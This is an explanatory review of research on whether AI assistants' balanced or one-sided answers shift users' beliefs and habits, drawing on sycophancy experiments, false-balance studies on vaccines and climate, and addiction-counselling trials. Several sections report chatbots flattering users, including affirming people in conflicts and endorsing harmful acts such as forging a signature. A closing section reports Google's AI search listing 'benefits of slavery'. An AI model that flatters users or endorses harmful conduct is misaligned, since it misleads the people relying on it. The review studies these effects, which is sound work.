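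In the experiment, 105 people used a chatbot with no special instructions, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points. The researchers could not distinguish its effects from those of a chatbot told to provide confirming evidence. A default assistant can be one-sided without being asked, at least when the user starts with a guess. Users who ask for arguments on both sides give the assistant a reason to look for evidence against their guess.

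A user who knows how the AI chose its examples can avoid the error. If the AI always offers even numbers to someone who guesses "even", then even numbers are equally likely under both rules, and the odds should stay at 1:1.

### Slanted advice that narrowed the gap

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after talking with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking with one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

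The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, compared with having no chatbot, using it narrowed the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. The gap shrank at least marginally in 10 of the 30 tasks and grew in only one. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the gap to grow.

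Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this benefit, but the gap was still not significantly larger than without a chatbot. Choices also converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more objective facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery from a chatbot and discount it, but still learn from the information it provides. Consistent with this, the gap shrank less among people who used AI less often.

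This experiment is one of the more useful ones for judging balanced answers because the ordinary chatbot's advice resembles an uneven list of pros and cons. It also compares chatbot users with people who made the same decisions alone, which many other experiments don't do. But choosing how to invest money is different from defending a view on abortion. Most participants had probably never faced these exact decisions, so they had little to defend, while Rathje and colleagues deliberately picked issues that divide Americans. This experiment also measured the gap between opposed groups, while Rathje and colleagues measured extremity.

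### People who hear that they were right

Few people have a settled position on a quarrel with a friend the way they might on gun control, but they have a strong interest in the answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a chatbot takes their side.

The researchers first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that every one of these posters had. On average, 11 AI models still affirmed the poster's actions 51 percent of the time. For a separate set of harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, 47 percent of the models' replies that took a clear side endorsed the action.

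Three experiments with a total of 2,405 people then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
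|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first version | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, second version | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The figures compare people whose chatbot affirmed them with people whose chatbot did not. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that no group made up its mind without AI, so the difference could come from affirming replies making people surer of themselves, critical replies making them doubt themselves, or both. Nobody in these experiments received a balanced answer, which would fall somewhere between affirming and critical.

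Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed these judgments. Content mattered more than delivery, as it did for Rathje and colleagues. Affirmation seems more important here than in their political experiment, but it is hard to separate from the choice of facts. Iyer notes that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's perspective. This omission is much like leaving out opposing evidence.

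This is also some of the clearest evidence that a chatbot can make bad behaviour seem more acceptable to the person responsible for it. The replies did so by approving of the behaviour, which a bare list does not do. A list of reasons for and against apologizing would normally mention the other person's feelings, so it should excuse the user less than an affirming reply does, though it might excuse them more than a reply that plainly says they were wrong.

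### Slant in an answer that looks balanced

An answer can cover both sides and still favour one through its choice of facts, their number or their wording. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) tested a subtler influence than open persuasion. Democrats and Republicans made political decisions after talking with a model that had a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no bias, without being told which. People who recognized the bias were influenced no less than people who did not. Those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

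If noticing a slant does not protect people from it, a disclaimer at the end of an uneven list may not help much either. That result fits poorly with Conlon and Schwardmann's idea that users discount a chatbot's bias. To discount a bias, people need to know how much evidence the chatbot left out, which they can't learn just by recognizing that an answer leans left or right. Users may also expect an assistant to flatter them but not to slant its answers politically.

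Hackenburg and colleagues' figure of 0.3 points per claim allows a very rough estimate of the effect of an uneven list. Suppose an assistant gives six factual claims on one side and four on the other, which is close to the imbalance Conlon and Schwardmann found. If every claim has the same effect, the surplus of two would move readers about 0.6 points out of 100. A nine-to-one split would move them about 2.4 points. Both are well below the seven points for a persuasive message of 200 words.

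The estimate comes from conversations in which every claim supported the same position, so it may not hold when opposing claims appear together. It also treats all claims as equally convincing, though one striking fact could outweigh several dull ones. A false claim could persuade readers as much as a true one if they cannot tell them apart.

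## Does equal space for weak claims distort beliefs about facts?

Listing equal numbers of points for and against a claim can mislead readers when the evidence favors one side, a problem known as false balance. Suppose an assistant answers "Do vaccines cause autism?" with three points for and three against. The evidence is strongly against a link, but the reader may come away thinking that doctors disagree, even if each point accurately reports what somebody has claimed.

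The layout of an answer can be evidence of how divided experts are. Suppose a reader thinks experts are equally likely to be evenly split on a question or nearly unanimous, and expects an assistant to write two equal columns for 90 percent of the questions that split experts and 30 percent of those that don't. Seeing two equal columns should then raise the reader's estimate of the chance of a split from 50 to 75 percent. But if the assistant writes two equal columns for every question, the estimate should stay at 50 percent. Readers who don't know how often an assistant uses the format can therefore reason sensibly and still be wrong.

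The psychologist David Rapp describes the same problem in the news (Northwestern University, 2022). If 99 doctors recommended surgery and one disagreed, he says, most people would listen to the 99. Yet broadcasters often pair one climate scientist with one denier, "as if it's a 50-50 split".

### Balanced news about vaccines and autism

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. The first gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, much as a bare pro and con list would. The others gave only the claims against a link, only the claims for one, or unrelated information. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

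In Dixon and Clarke's analysis, the article seemed to make people less certain by making them think that medical experts disagreed. Random assignment shows that the article caused both changes, but not which came first. People might instead have begun to doubt vaccines and then assumed that some experts doubted them too.

The same researchers repeated the design with 320 undergraduates in *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013). Students who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe and less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. Most undergraduates won't face that decision for years, so their stated intentions are weak evidence of what they will do.

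British news coverage gave both sides of a dispute over whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. The Open University's *MMR and the media* describes a survey in which the share of respondents who thought the evidence was equal on both sides rose from 39 percent in April 2002 to 53 percent in October, although the evidence overwhelmingly showed that the vaccine was safe. Van der Linden and colleagues report in *Written Evidence (CVX0016)* to the UK Parliament that MMR vaccination fell from 92 percent in 1995 to 80 percent in 2003, but they acknowledge that this does not prove that the coverage caused the fall. Even if it did, parents may have reacted to alarming stories about autism rather than to the balanced format.

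### When readers know how many experts agree

An obvious remedy is to tell readers how many experts are on each side. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether opposing comments still distort people's impressions when they have those exact numbers.

In the main experiment, 393 Americans each read one statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of economists agreed with it, disagreed or were uncertain. Ninety-three percent of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. Thirty-eight percent agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 percent disagreed. About half the participants also read a short comment from an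 economist who agreed with the statement and another from one who disagreed.

The comments contain no information about how many economists hold each view. Koehler asked participants how likely two randomly chosen panel members were to share an opinion. The correct answer depends only on the percentages, and is about 87 percent for the carbon tax and 35 percent for the minimum wage. But on the issues where economists largely agreed, people who read the comments perceived less agreement than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less inclined to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. On the issues that divided economists, the comments made little difference.

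The distortion was clearest when people rated agreement in general terms. It was weaker when they estimated the probability of agreement for two economists, and not statistically reliable when they predicted how many of another 20 economists would agree. People may use the figures fairly well when asked for a number but still let the comments affect their overall impression.

Koehler found something similar with films. In three experiments, people saw how many critics had given a film positive, mixed or negative reviews, then estimated its overall score out of 100. Some also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews. In the third experiment, these excerpts lowered the average estimate for good films from 88.9 to 84.0 and hardly changed it for mediocre ones. People who had read the excerpts also rated agreement among the critics about one standard deviation lower than people who hadn't.

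Koehler told participants how the comments and excerpts had been selected, so they had no reason to infer an even split from seeing one from each side. He offers several explanations. People may give a dissenting comment too much weight given how it was selected, or may picture the profession as two camps after seeing one person from each. The conflict itself may also make them feel unsure. The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right. Koehler suggests showing comments in proportion to the number of experts behind them, which should help if people are picturing two camps.

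Two short comments with no verdict are close to a brief balanced answer, so these results are unusually relevant to AI assistants. However, Koehler studied what people thought the experts believed, and readers can misjudge the experts without changing their own minds. Every participant also saw the figures, so the experiments show that some distortion remained despite the figures, but not how much the figures prevented.

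Earlier studies gave less consistent results. Koehler describes one on global warming in which adding a dissenting expert's comment did not reliably change how certain the science seemed. In another, pairs of conflicting news articles made one scientific issue seem less certain and another more certain.

### Warnings and statements of consensus

Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested two remedies on 714 Americans. They wrote a mock news article in which some scientists presented evidence that humans are warming the climate and others rejected it. Before the article, some participants read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming. Others read a warning, called an inoculation, that explained how the tobacco industry had staged a debate to make settled science look uncertain. All participants then estimated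 the percentage of climate scientists who agree.

| What participants read | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| Balanced article | 63.5% |
| Warning, then article | 70.0% |
| Consensus statement, then article | 86.1% |
| Both, then article | 83.9% |

The article lowered estimates by 5.4 points, a drop that was barely statistically significant. The warning eliminated this drop. The consensus statement raised estimates by 22.6 points compared with the article alone, about four times the drop, and adding the warning to it did not raise estimates further.

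People who read only the warning still underestimated the share of scientists who agree by 27 points, because the warning about false balance didn't include that figure. The consensus statement did include it, and people read the statement shortly before Cook and colleagues asked them for the number, so it may have worked better partly because they remembered the figure. Participants' own acceptance of human-caused warming changed much less. It was about a sixth of a standard deviation lower after the article than without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

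Cook and colleagues report that the article lowered estimates most among strong supporters of free markets, whose estimates were already lower, which would widen an existing divide. But their analysis of free-market views left out people who had read no article, so it does not show whether the larger drop among strong supporters was more than chance.

Imundo and Rapp (2022) tested a statement of the weight of evidence placed after the balanced text rather than before it. In three experiments on climate change, reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared alongside it. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. When people then read the weight-of-evidence statement, their belief in climate change and their estimates of expert agreement rose instead. Such a statement might therefore work at either the start or the end of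 an assistant's answer.

The comparison groups had different information, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Koehler's, in which exact figures left some distortion. Koehler's comparison group knew how many experts agreed, so opposing comments could hardly improve their answers. The comparison group in the climate experiment guessed 69 percent, when the true figure is about 97. A statement of consensus could raise that guess substantially even if the article then lowered it. People who read both still ended 11 points short of 97 percent. The article may have caused some of that shortfall, but nobody in the experiment read the statement without the article.

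The form of the statement may also matter. Koehler cites an experiment on vaccines and autism in which figures on expert agreement protected readers' own beliefs better when shown beside a photograph of scientists from the majority.

### Whether equal space is the cause

All these experiments compare people who read the weak claim with people who didn't, or who also read a remedy. None varies the length of the weak claim, so they cannot show that equal space causes the harm. Equal space may not be the cause, because Imundo and Rapp found that contrarian views also lowered estimates of expert agreement when they appeared alone.

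Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, came closer to testing the proportions directly. In three experiments, 887 students in Germany watched a mock television debate about a vaccine against an invented disease. The panel had either three vaccine deniers and three advocates, or one denier and five advocates. The arguments were the same in both versions. In the first two experiments, at most one person from each side spoke, and in the third the researchers divided the arguments among all the guests.

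They also varied whether the advocates answered the denier or stayed silent. In the second and third experiments, some students first read a general explanation of false balance, which did not mention vaccines or which side the evidence supported. The table shows the average change in students' intention to get vaccinated, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
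| Three advocates, three deniers | −11.0 | −6.0 |
| Five advocates, one denier | −10.3 | −8.3 |
| No warning | −13.9 | −9.1 |
| Warning | −7.4 | −5.2 |
| Advocates silent | −15.5 | −12.7 |
| Advocates answered | −5.9 | −1.4 |

Students who had neither the warning nor an answer to the denier lost 19 points in the second experiment and 15 in the third. The warning reduced the loss by a little under half, and answering the denier reduced it by 62 percent in one experiment and 89 percent in the other. Students who had both lost about 3 points in the second experiment and none in the third.

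Changing the panel from three advocates against three opponents to five against one did not reliably change viewers' intentions in any experiment. If viewers took the mix of guests as a sample of expert opinion, a five-to-one majority should have reduced the damage. Schmid and colleagues note that five to one may not look overwhelming, and that viewers may have treated the advocates as a single source because they all worked for the same health office. A 97 percent consensus is about 32 to one, so even the five-to-one panel underrepresented it.

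Shortening the weaker column may therefore do little good if the assistant leaves the claims in it unanswered. SESP Magazine (2022) similarly argues that equal time in interviews is especially misleading if the interviewer does not challenge guests or ask for evidence. However, columns of text differ from a television panel, and no experiment here varied the length of the columns.

A warning may also have less effect elsewhere than it had on these students. They were more educated than the general public and had never heard of the disease, and some may have guessed from the warning what the researchers hoped to find.

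### People who already believe the weak claim

In *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*, Liekefett and Becker (2026) studied 1,124 people in Germany who believed that homeopathy works better than a placebo. Participants in the main groups read about individual studies that supported homeopathy, and also read that the evidence as a whole shows it works no better than a placebo. This combination is closer to a weighted answer than to false balance, because readers learned which side had the better evidence.

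In the first two experiments, participants rated the trustworthiness of research on homeopathy after each text. Afterwards, a smaller share of them said they believed in homeopathy than in a group that had read nothing about it. The share was 39 percentage points lower in the first experiment and 23 points lower in the second when the favourable studies came first, and 16 and 13 points lower when the consensus came first. So believers who read both sides moved toward the scientific view on average.

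Liekefett and Becker attribute the advantage of putting the favourable studies first to people's wish to be consistent. Believers who had just read welcome results rated the research as trustworthy, which made it awkward to then dismiss the same research. In the third experiment, they left out the rating between the texts for some participants. With the rating, outright disbelief was 18 points higher when the favourable studies came first. Without it, disbelief was 3 points lower, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

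Users do not normally stop halfway through a chatbot's answer to rate the research, so the order of its two sides probably matters little. A chatbot could ask users whether they trust the research before revealing the consensus, but that would be a persuasion technique rather than a balanced answer.

Another group in the third experiment read only the scientific consensus, and more of them gave up their belief than in any group that read both texts. The difference was significant for three of the four groups that read both. The exception was the group that read the favourable studies first, with a rating between the two texts. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, but the results fit O'Keefe's finding that unanswered objections slightly weaken a message. They fit less well with Xu and Petty's work on two-sided messages, which measured openness to the other side rather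 than a change of belief.

Mentioning the favourable studies therefore had a drawback even when readers also learned that better evidence outweighed them. Liekefett and Becker still see reasons to include them, because doing so is more honest about the evidence and a believer would probably bring them up anyway in a real conversation. The consensus would then come first and the favourable studies second, which was the order that worked worst when people rated the research between the two.

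The main analyses left out people who already accepted the consensus or were unsure. The favourable studies might have been new to these people and given them a reason to doubt the consensus.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Balance is false only when one side has much better evidence. Assistants may not easily fall into false balance on the best-known scientific questions. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open language models with prompts that expressed doubt about climate change, vaccines or evolution, and found that the models did not shift toward false balance. But a user who asks directly for the arguments on both sides, rather than expressing doubt, could still get equal space for each. Assistants may also do worse on less famous topics.

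Questions about harmful acts often mix facts with values. "Does smacking harm children?" is largely a question of fact. Researchers can compare children who are smacked with similar children who are not, and an assistant can say how strong the evidence is. "Is a parent ever justified in smacking a child?" also depends on how much harm is acceptable and what rights parents and children have. Evidence alone cannot settle that, so giving two moral positions equal space is not automatically false balance. But people disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers, and if some do, equal space could mislead there too.

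Arguments about values usually include factual claims. A list of reasons for smacking might say that it improves children's behaviour in the long run, which is either true or false. An assistant can leave the moral question open and still say which factual claims on each side are well supported.

Giving equal space to both sides of a moral question could also mislead readers about how many people hold each view, which is a matter of fact. They might assume an even split when nearly everyone condemns the act. Koehler's results make this plausible, but his participants judged the opinions of economists and film critics, not the moral views of the general public.

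## Does weighing the benefits of a harmful habit make people keep it?

Most of the experiments on false balance measured what people believed or said they would do. Addiction researchers have also asked people how much they drank or smoked in the weeks after they weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the habit. In this exercise, called decisional balance, a client lists the pros and cons of changing a behaviour, usually with a counsellor's help. The list can look much like an AI assistant's reply to a heavy drinker who asks for the pros and cons of cutting down, except that clients come up with the reasons themselves.

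### From Franklin's two columns to a counselling exercise

In 1772, Joseph Priestley asked Benjamin Franklin for advice on a difficult decision, and Franklin described the method he used himself. He divided a sheet of paper into two columns, "Pro" and "Con", and spent three or four days adding reasons as they occurred to him. He then judged how much each reason weighed and crossed out reasons on opposite sides that balanced. If one pro seemed to equal two cons, he crossed out all three. He waited another day or two in case he had missed anything, then based his decision on what was left.

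A bare list of pros and cons from an assistant doesn't show how much each one matters to the user. Suppose a drinker lists three benefits of drinking and two drawbacks, one of which is liver disease. If he thinks liver disease matters as much as all three benefits together, he crosses out those four reasons and is left with one drawback, which is a reason to cut down. A reader who only counted the entries would see three reasons to drink and two not to.

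The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann turned the idea into a formal procedure in the 1970s. Their grid had 16 cells, which covered practical and emotional gains and losses, for the client and for other people, under each of two choices. Later researchers reduced it to four. For a student thinking about drinking less, the four cells might contain:

| | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
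| Drink as much as now | Parties are more fun | Hangovers and missed lectures |
| Drink less | More money, better sleep | Friends may tease |

Janis and Mann meant the procedure for people facing a hard choice, and their counsellor did not favour either option. They hoped that people who looked thoroughly at both sides would have fewer regrets. Other counsellors then adopted it to encourage change, partly because the pros of changing tend to grow relative to the cons as people get closer to changing. But this doesn't mean that listing both sides brings anyone closer to changing. If the two sides are about equal, the exercise may only confirm the client's indecision.

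### How motivational interviewing differs

Motivational interviewing, which the psychologist William Miller introduced in 1983, deliberately treats the two sides unequally. The counsellor listens sympathetically and asks questions that lead clients to give their own reasons for changing. The counsellor would ask the student in the table about the missed lectures and the money. If the student said that parties are dull without a drink, the counsellor would acknowledge this without asking for more. Early handbooks listed decisional balance as one of the method's tools, so some trials combine the two.

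A New Zealand trial with people dependent on alcohol suggests that steering clients toward change matters. It compared motivational interviewing, which does this, with supportive counselling that did not try to. Six months later, people who had motivational interviewing had lower rates of heavy drinking, while those who had the neutral counselling did no better than people who had only the usual treatment. The neutral counsellors did not set out to make clients list the benefits of drinking, so the trial supports drawing out reasons to change but provides less evidence on whether discussing reasons to keep drinking does harm.

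One theory is that people who hear themselves defend a habit become more attached to it. Clients who voice more arguments against changing during counselling are less likely to change, but reluctant clients would make more of these arguments anyway. Experiments show that counsellors can get clients to say more in favour of change, so what clients say could affect whether they change, but these experiments don't prove that it does.

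### Trials with student drinkers

*Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* (Gaume, McCambridge and colleagues, 2014) describes three studies of the decisional balance exercise, all with US college students. In the first, Collins and Carey (2005) randomly assigned 131 students with alcohol-related problems to a 30-minute decisional balance discussion, a written version, or a control group that only answered questions. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they drank or how many problems drinking caused them, two weeks or six months later. With about 44 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 of a standard deviation or more, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

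Carey and colleagues (2006) then tested the exercise as an addition to motivational interviewing. They gave 509 heavy-drinking students an ordinary motivational interview, the same kind of interview with a decisional balance module, or neither. A month later, students who had the ordinary interview had improved more than the control group on every measure of drinking, but students who had also done the exercise had not. Carey and colleagues suggested that the exercise had reminded students of what they got out of drinking.

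This is the strongest evidence against the exercise, but one version of a treatment can beat a control group while another narrowly fails to, even if the two versions hardly differ. To show that the exercise made the interview less effective, researchers have to compare the two versions directly. Gaume and colleagues also report that the reductions in risk after both versions lasted through the year of follow-up. The exercise may have weakened the interview's benefit, but it does not seem to have eliminated it.

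The third study's result was more favourable. LaBrie, Pedersen and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing heavy drinking in college males with the decisional balance*, interviewed 47 men about their drinking and sexual behaviour, then had them list the pros and cons of drinking less. A month later, the men reported drinking on fewer days and having fewer drinks each time, while their sexual behaviour had not changed. The study had no control group, but the unchanged sexual behaviour partly makes up for this, because a general wish to live more safely would probably have affected both habits. A later study swapped the topics and found that condom use rose while drinking stayed the same. Still, the men may have reported an improvement in whichever habit they had weighed up because they knew the interviewer was hoping for one.

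LaBrie and colleagues concluded that the exercise could work as a treatment by itself. But after helping the men list both sides, the interviewer asked them to expand on their most important reasons for drinking less. The study therefore tested a balanced list followed by a one-sided conversation, and the conversation may have produced most of the benefit.

Neither trial with a control group found that students drank more after the exercise than students who had no counselling. The evidence supports the narrower worry that talking about the benefits of drinking can make good counselling less effective.

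Two studies of people with alcohol problems linked weighing the pros and cons of drinking to worse outcomes. In one, people who had not done this during their first year of recovery were twice as likely to stay in remission over five years as people who had. In the other, outpatients drank more heavily when their counsellors had focused more on their mixed feelings. Neither study assigned people at random to weigh the two sides, so the weighing may have been a sign of trouble rather than its cause. Someone struggling to stay sober has more reason to go over the pros and cons, and a counsellor has more mixed feelings to explore with a reluctant client.

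### Smokers who saw more to like in smoking

Krigel, Grobe and colleagues (2017), in *Motivational interviewing and the decisional balance procedure for cessation induction in smokers*, measured attitudes as well as behaviour. They assigned 82 college smokers who did not intend to quit to a single session of either health education about quitting or decisional balance, which meant going through the pros and cons of smoking in the style of motivational interviewing. Students in the decisional balance group saw more advantages in smoking afterwards than before, while those in the health education group saw fewer. The groups differed by half a standard deviation, with a 95 percent range from 0.1 to 1.0.

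Of the trials on decisional balance, this one comes closest to showing legitimation, because the exercise led students who smoked to see more advantages in smoking, though this does not show that they found it acceptable. Both groups smoked less and made more attempts to quit, with no significant difference between them. Changes in how students saw the advantages of smoking did not predict who cut down or quit. Students did better if they came to see more drawbacks in smoking and got on well with the counsellor.

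The trial had about 41 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference in smoking of half a standard deviation, which takes about 64 per group to detect reliably. Every group also received counselling, so some of the students might have cut down without it.

Motivational interviewing may have the opposite effect on how smokers see the advantages of smoking. In *The effect of online motivational interviewing on pregnant women's smoking cessation behaviour*, women who had the interviews ended up seeing fewer advantages and more drawbacks in smoking than a control group did. They already saw more drawbacks by the first follow-up, but the difference in advantages appeared only at the last one. Pregnancy is a strong reason to quit, so these women may have responded differently from students with no plans to stop.

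### People who have already decided

The effect of weighing both sides may depend on whether a person has already decided. Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) ran four experiments in which people considered the positive and negative consequences of pursuing one of their own goals. People who were still undecided became less committed to the goal, while people who had already decided to pursue it became more committed. In the fourth experiment, these changes in commitment predicted how much participants later did to pursue the goal.

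Nenkov and Gollwitzer explain the rise in commitment as a defensive reaction. When people think about the drawbacks of something they have decided to do, they justify the decision by giving its advantages extra weight. A trial among existing members of a fitness centre had a similar result. Members who were telephoned and went through the pros and cons of continuing to attend kept up their attendance better than those who discussed smoking instead or did neither.

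If opinions followed this pattern, reading both sides would make committed people firmer and undecided people more doubtful. The death penalty and minimum wage experiments found little sign that mixed evidence moves opposing groups further apart. The results may differ because people in the goal experiments thought of the drawbacks themselves, so they could choose ones that were easy to answer. People may also find it easier to strengthen their commitment to a goal by an act of will than to strengthen a belief about whether executions deter murder.

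For a harmful habit, the direction of the effect would depend on what the person has decided. The exercise might make someone who has resolved to quit smoking more determined, and it might lead someone who is undecided to put off quitting. By the same reasoning, someone who has decided to keep smoking might become more attached to it. The students in Krigel and colleagues' study fit that prediction in their views of smoking but not in how much they smoked. They also had no plan to quit, which is not quite the same as having decided to continue.

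### Why the reviews disagree

Meta-analyses of decisional balance point in opposite directions. Gaume and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 62 studies of college drinkers, in which programmes that included the exercise were slightly better at reducing alcohol-related problems in the short term (p = 0.05). In a later meta-analysis by some of the same researchers, face-to-face programmes that included it reduced the amount students drank by less than those that did not (p = 0.04). The two results concern different outcomes, and both are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The later meta-analysis compared seven studies that used the exercise with 26 that did not, and these studies may also have differed in other ways, such as programme length or the counsellors' skill.

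A third meta-analysis found that programmes giving students feedback on their drinking worked better with the exercise than without it. But two of its 12 studies had not actually used the exercise, and nine could not separate its effect from that of the rest of the programme. The remaining study, the 2006 trial with 509 heavy drinkers, had found the opposite.

William Miller and Gary Rose reviewed the research and concluded that counsellors who want to help undecided clients change should leave the exercise out. Miller was comparing the exercise with a method he had invented, which might have made him less sympathetic to the exercise, but he was also reversing a recommendation from his own handbook. Gaume and colleagues more cautiously describe the findings as mixed but leaning toward harm.

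The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism's *Skills training, alcohol focus*, part of a US government guide for colleges, is more favourable. It rates the exercise on its own as moderately effective, based on four to six studies, with benefits in the first six months and mixed results after that.

The institute and Miller and Rose disagree partly because they ask different questions. The institute considers whether a college should offer a cheap exercise without any other counselling. Miller and Rose consider whether a counsellor should spend time on reasons against change when they could be drawing out reasons for it. The exercise could be better than doing nothing but worse than drawing out reasons for change. Miller and Rose's question is more relevant to developers of AI assistants, because an assistant can either list pros and cons or ask users what they would gain by changing.

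### When there is no right answer to steer toward

Miller and Rose still recommend decisional balance when a counsellor has good reason to stay neutral, for example with someone deciding whether to have children or donate an organ. They would not stay neutral about drink-driving, which endangers other people. Many cases fall in between, and counsellors disagree about how far they should influence a client.

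Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos and websites meant for medical decisions without a single right answer, such as whether to treat a cancer with surgery or radiotherapy. They set out the benefits and harms of each option. They resemble an assistant's reply more closely than a counselling exercise does, because patients read reasons that someone else has compiled. A good aid also gives the likelihood of each outcome, which makes it similar to a weighted answer. It succeeds if patients understand the options and choose according to what matters to them, whichever treatment they pick.

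Health services want smokers to quit. *A Novel Decision Aid to Encourage Smoking Cessation Among Patients* tested an aid that emphasized the benefits of quitting, at a US city clinic where most patients had low incomes. All the patients had motivational interviewing, and some also used the aid. Three months later, both groups were more ready to quit and had tried to, with no significant difference between them. The researchers suggest that the aid added little because, like the interview, it worked by starting a useful conversation. Because the aid favoured quitting, the trial does not show what balanced information would do.

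Both kinds of question can come up in one conversation. A smoker who asks whether to try nicotine patches or tablets needs a fair account of both, like the patient choosing a cancer treatment. If the same person asks whether to quit at all, equal lists of pros and cons would misrepresent the medical evidence, even though the decision is still the smoker's.

### Reasons people give and reasons they read

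Clients in the counselling trials thought of their own reasons, while most people who ask an assistant for pros and cons read reasons the assistant chose. The assistant's list could be safer than the counselling exercise, because reasons that people come up with themselves fit their own lives and may be harder to dismiss. But it could also be riskier, because an assistant might tell a drinker about benefits he had never considered.

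Psychologists call it self-persuasion when people convince themselves by producing arguments. Brown University School of Public Health's *New study finds surprising way to curb college-aged drinking harms* (2025) describes a trial of this approach with 585 heavy-drinking students. Some spent five to ten minutes writing about why and how to avoid alcohol-related problems, such as passing out, then explained what they had written to a research assistant or another student. A second group saw how their drinking compared with their peers', and a control group did neither. The students who wrote reported fewer problems than the control group but did not drink less, while those who saw the peer comparison drank less.

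*Mechanisms of change for two brief alcohol interventions* (DiBello, Neighbors and colleagues, 2025) looked for the reasons. The writing task had not made students less favourable toward heavy drinking. Their attitudes were 0.06 points more favourable than the control group's on a 5-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers expected students to feel uncomfortable about the gap between what they wrote and how they drank, but the task left them less uncomfortable than the control group. The researchers suggest that planning how to avoid problems may have reassured the students.

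The benefit may therefore have come from the plans rather than the one-sided reasons. No group wrote about both sides, so the trial did not test whether adding the benefits of drinking would have weakened the effect. It is a second case in which attitudes and behaviour did not change together. These students had fewer problems without becoming less favourable to heavy drinking, while Krigel and colleagues' smokers saw more advantages in smoking but cut down as much as the comparison group.

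The most direct comparison of producing arguments with reading them comes from politics. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view on an issue such as voting by mail. Of these, 469 argued with an AI chatbot that took the side opposite their assigned one, and 58 wrote an essay alone.

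Everyone who used the chatbot therefore encountered both sides. People defending their own view wrote familiar arguments and read opposing ones, while people arguing against their own view wrote the opposing arguments and read a defence of what they already believed. The first group moved further toward the opposing view than the second, by a fifth of a standard deviation (p = 0.021), which is the opposite of what we would expect if producing an argument were more persuasive than reading it. People who defended their own view with the chatbot also moved 0.43 standard deviations further than those who defended it in an essay.

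Earlier research found that people's own arguments change their attitudes more strongly and durably than other people's arguments do, but Zhu and colleagues note that this advantage shrinks when the arguments are hard to produce. The chatbot may have made a better case for the opposing view than participants could. An assistant might likewise make a better case for drinking than a drinker could, so reading its list is not necessarily safer than writing one.

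Arguing against their own view with the chatbot may have had a delayed effect on people. In the two weeks after the first session, they became slightly more inclined to consider other people's perspectives (0.17 standard deviations). The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it concerns empathy, not opinions on the issue.

These results do not easily apply to drinking or smoking. Participants argued about public policy and had to answer the chatbot, whereas a user can read a list and close the window without replying. None of the trials here gave drinkers or smokers only a list and then measured their habit. If a user keeps talking, the assistant's next question could matter more than its list. Asking what the user enjoys about drinking would repeat the part of the exercise that Carey and colleagues blamed for their result. Asking about the best reasons to cut down would do what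 LaBrie and colleagues' interviewer did.

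## Does a published case for harming others make it more acceptable?

In August 2023, people testing Google's experimental AI search found that it would list advantages of slavery. Gizmodo's *‘Benefits of Slavery:’ Google’s AI Search Gives Ridiculous and Wrong Answers* reports that a search for "benefits of slavery" returned entries such as "fueling the plantation economy" and "being a large capital asset", along with claims that slaves "developed specialized trades" and that some people called slavery "a benevolent, paternalistic institution". A search for "benefits of genocide" also produced a list, though it seemed to mix up reasons for acknowledging genocide with reasons for committing it.

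Lily Ray, a search engine specialist, discovered the answers, and Gizmodo got the same results when it repeated the searches. Google stopped showing AI answers for some of them as soon as Gizmodo asked for comment. A Google spokesperson later said that the answers lacked the context and nuance the company aims for, and that only people who had signed up for the experiment could see them.

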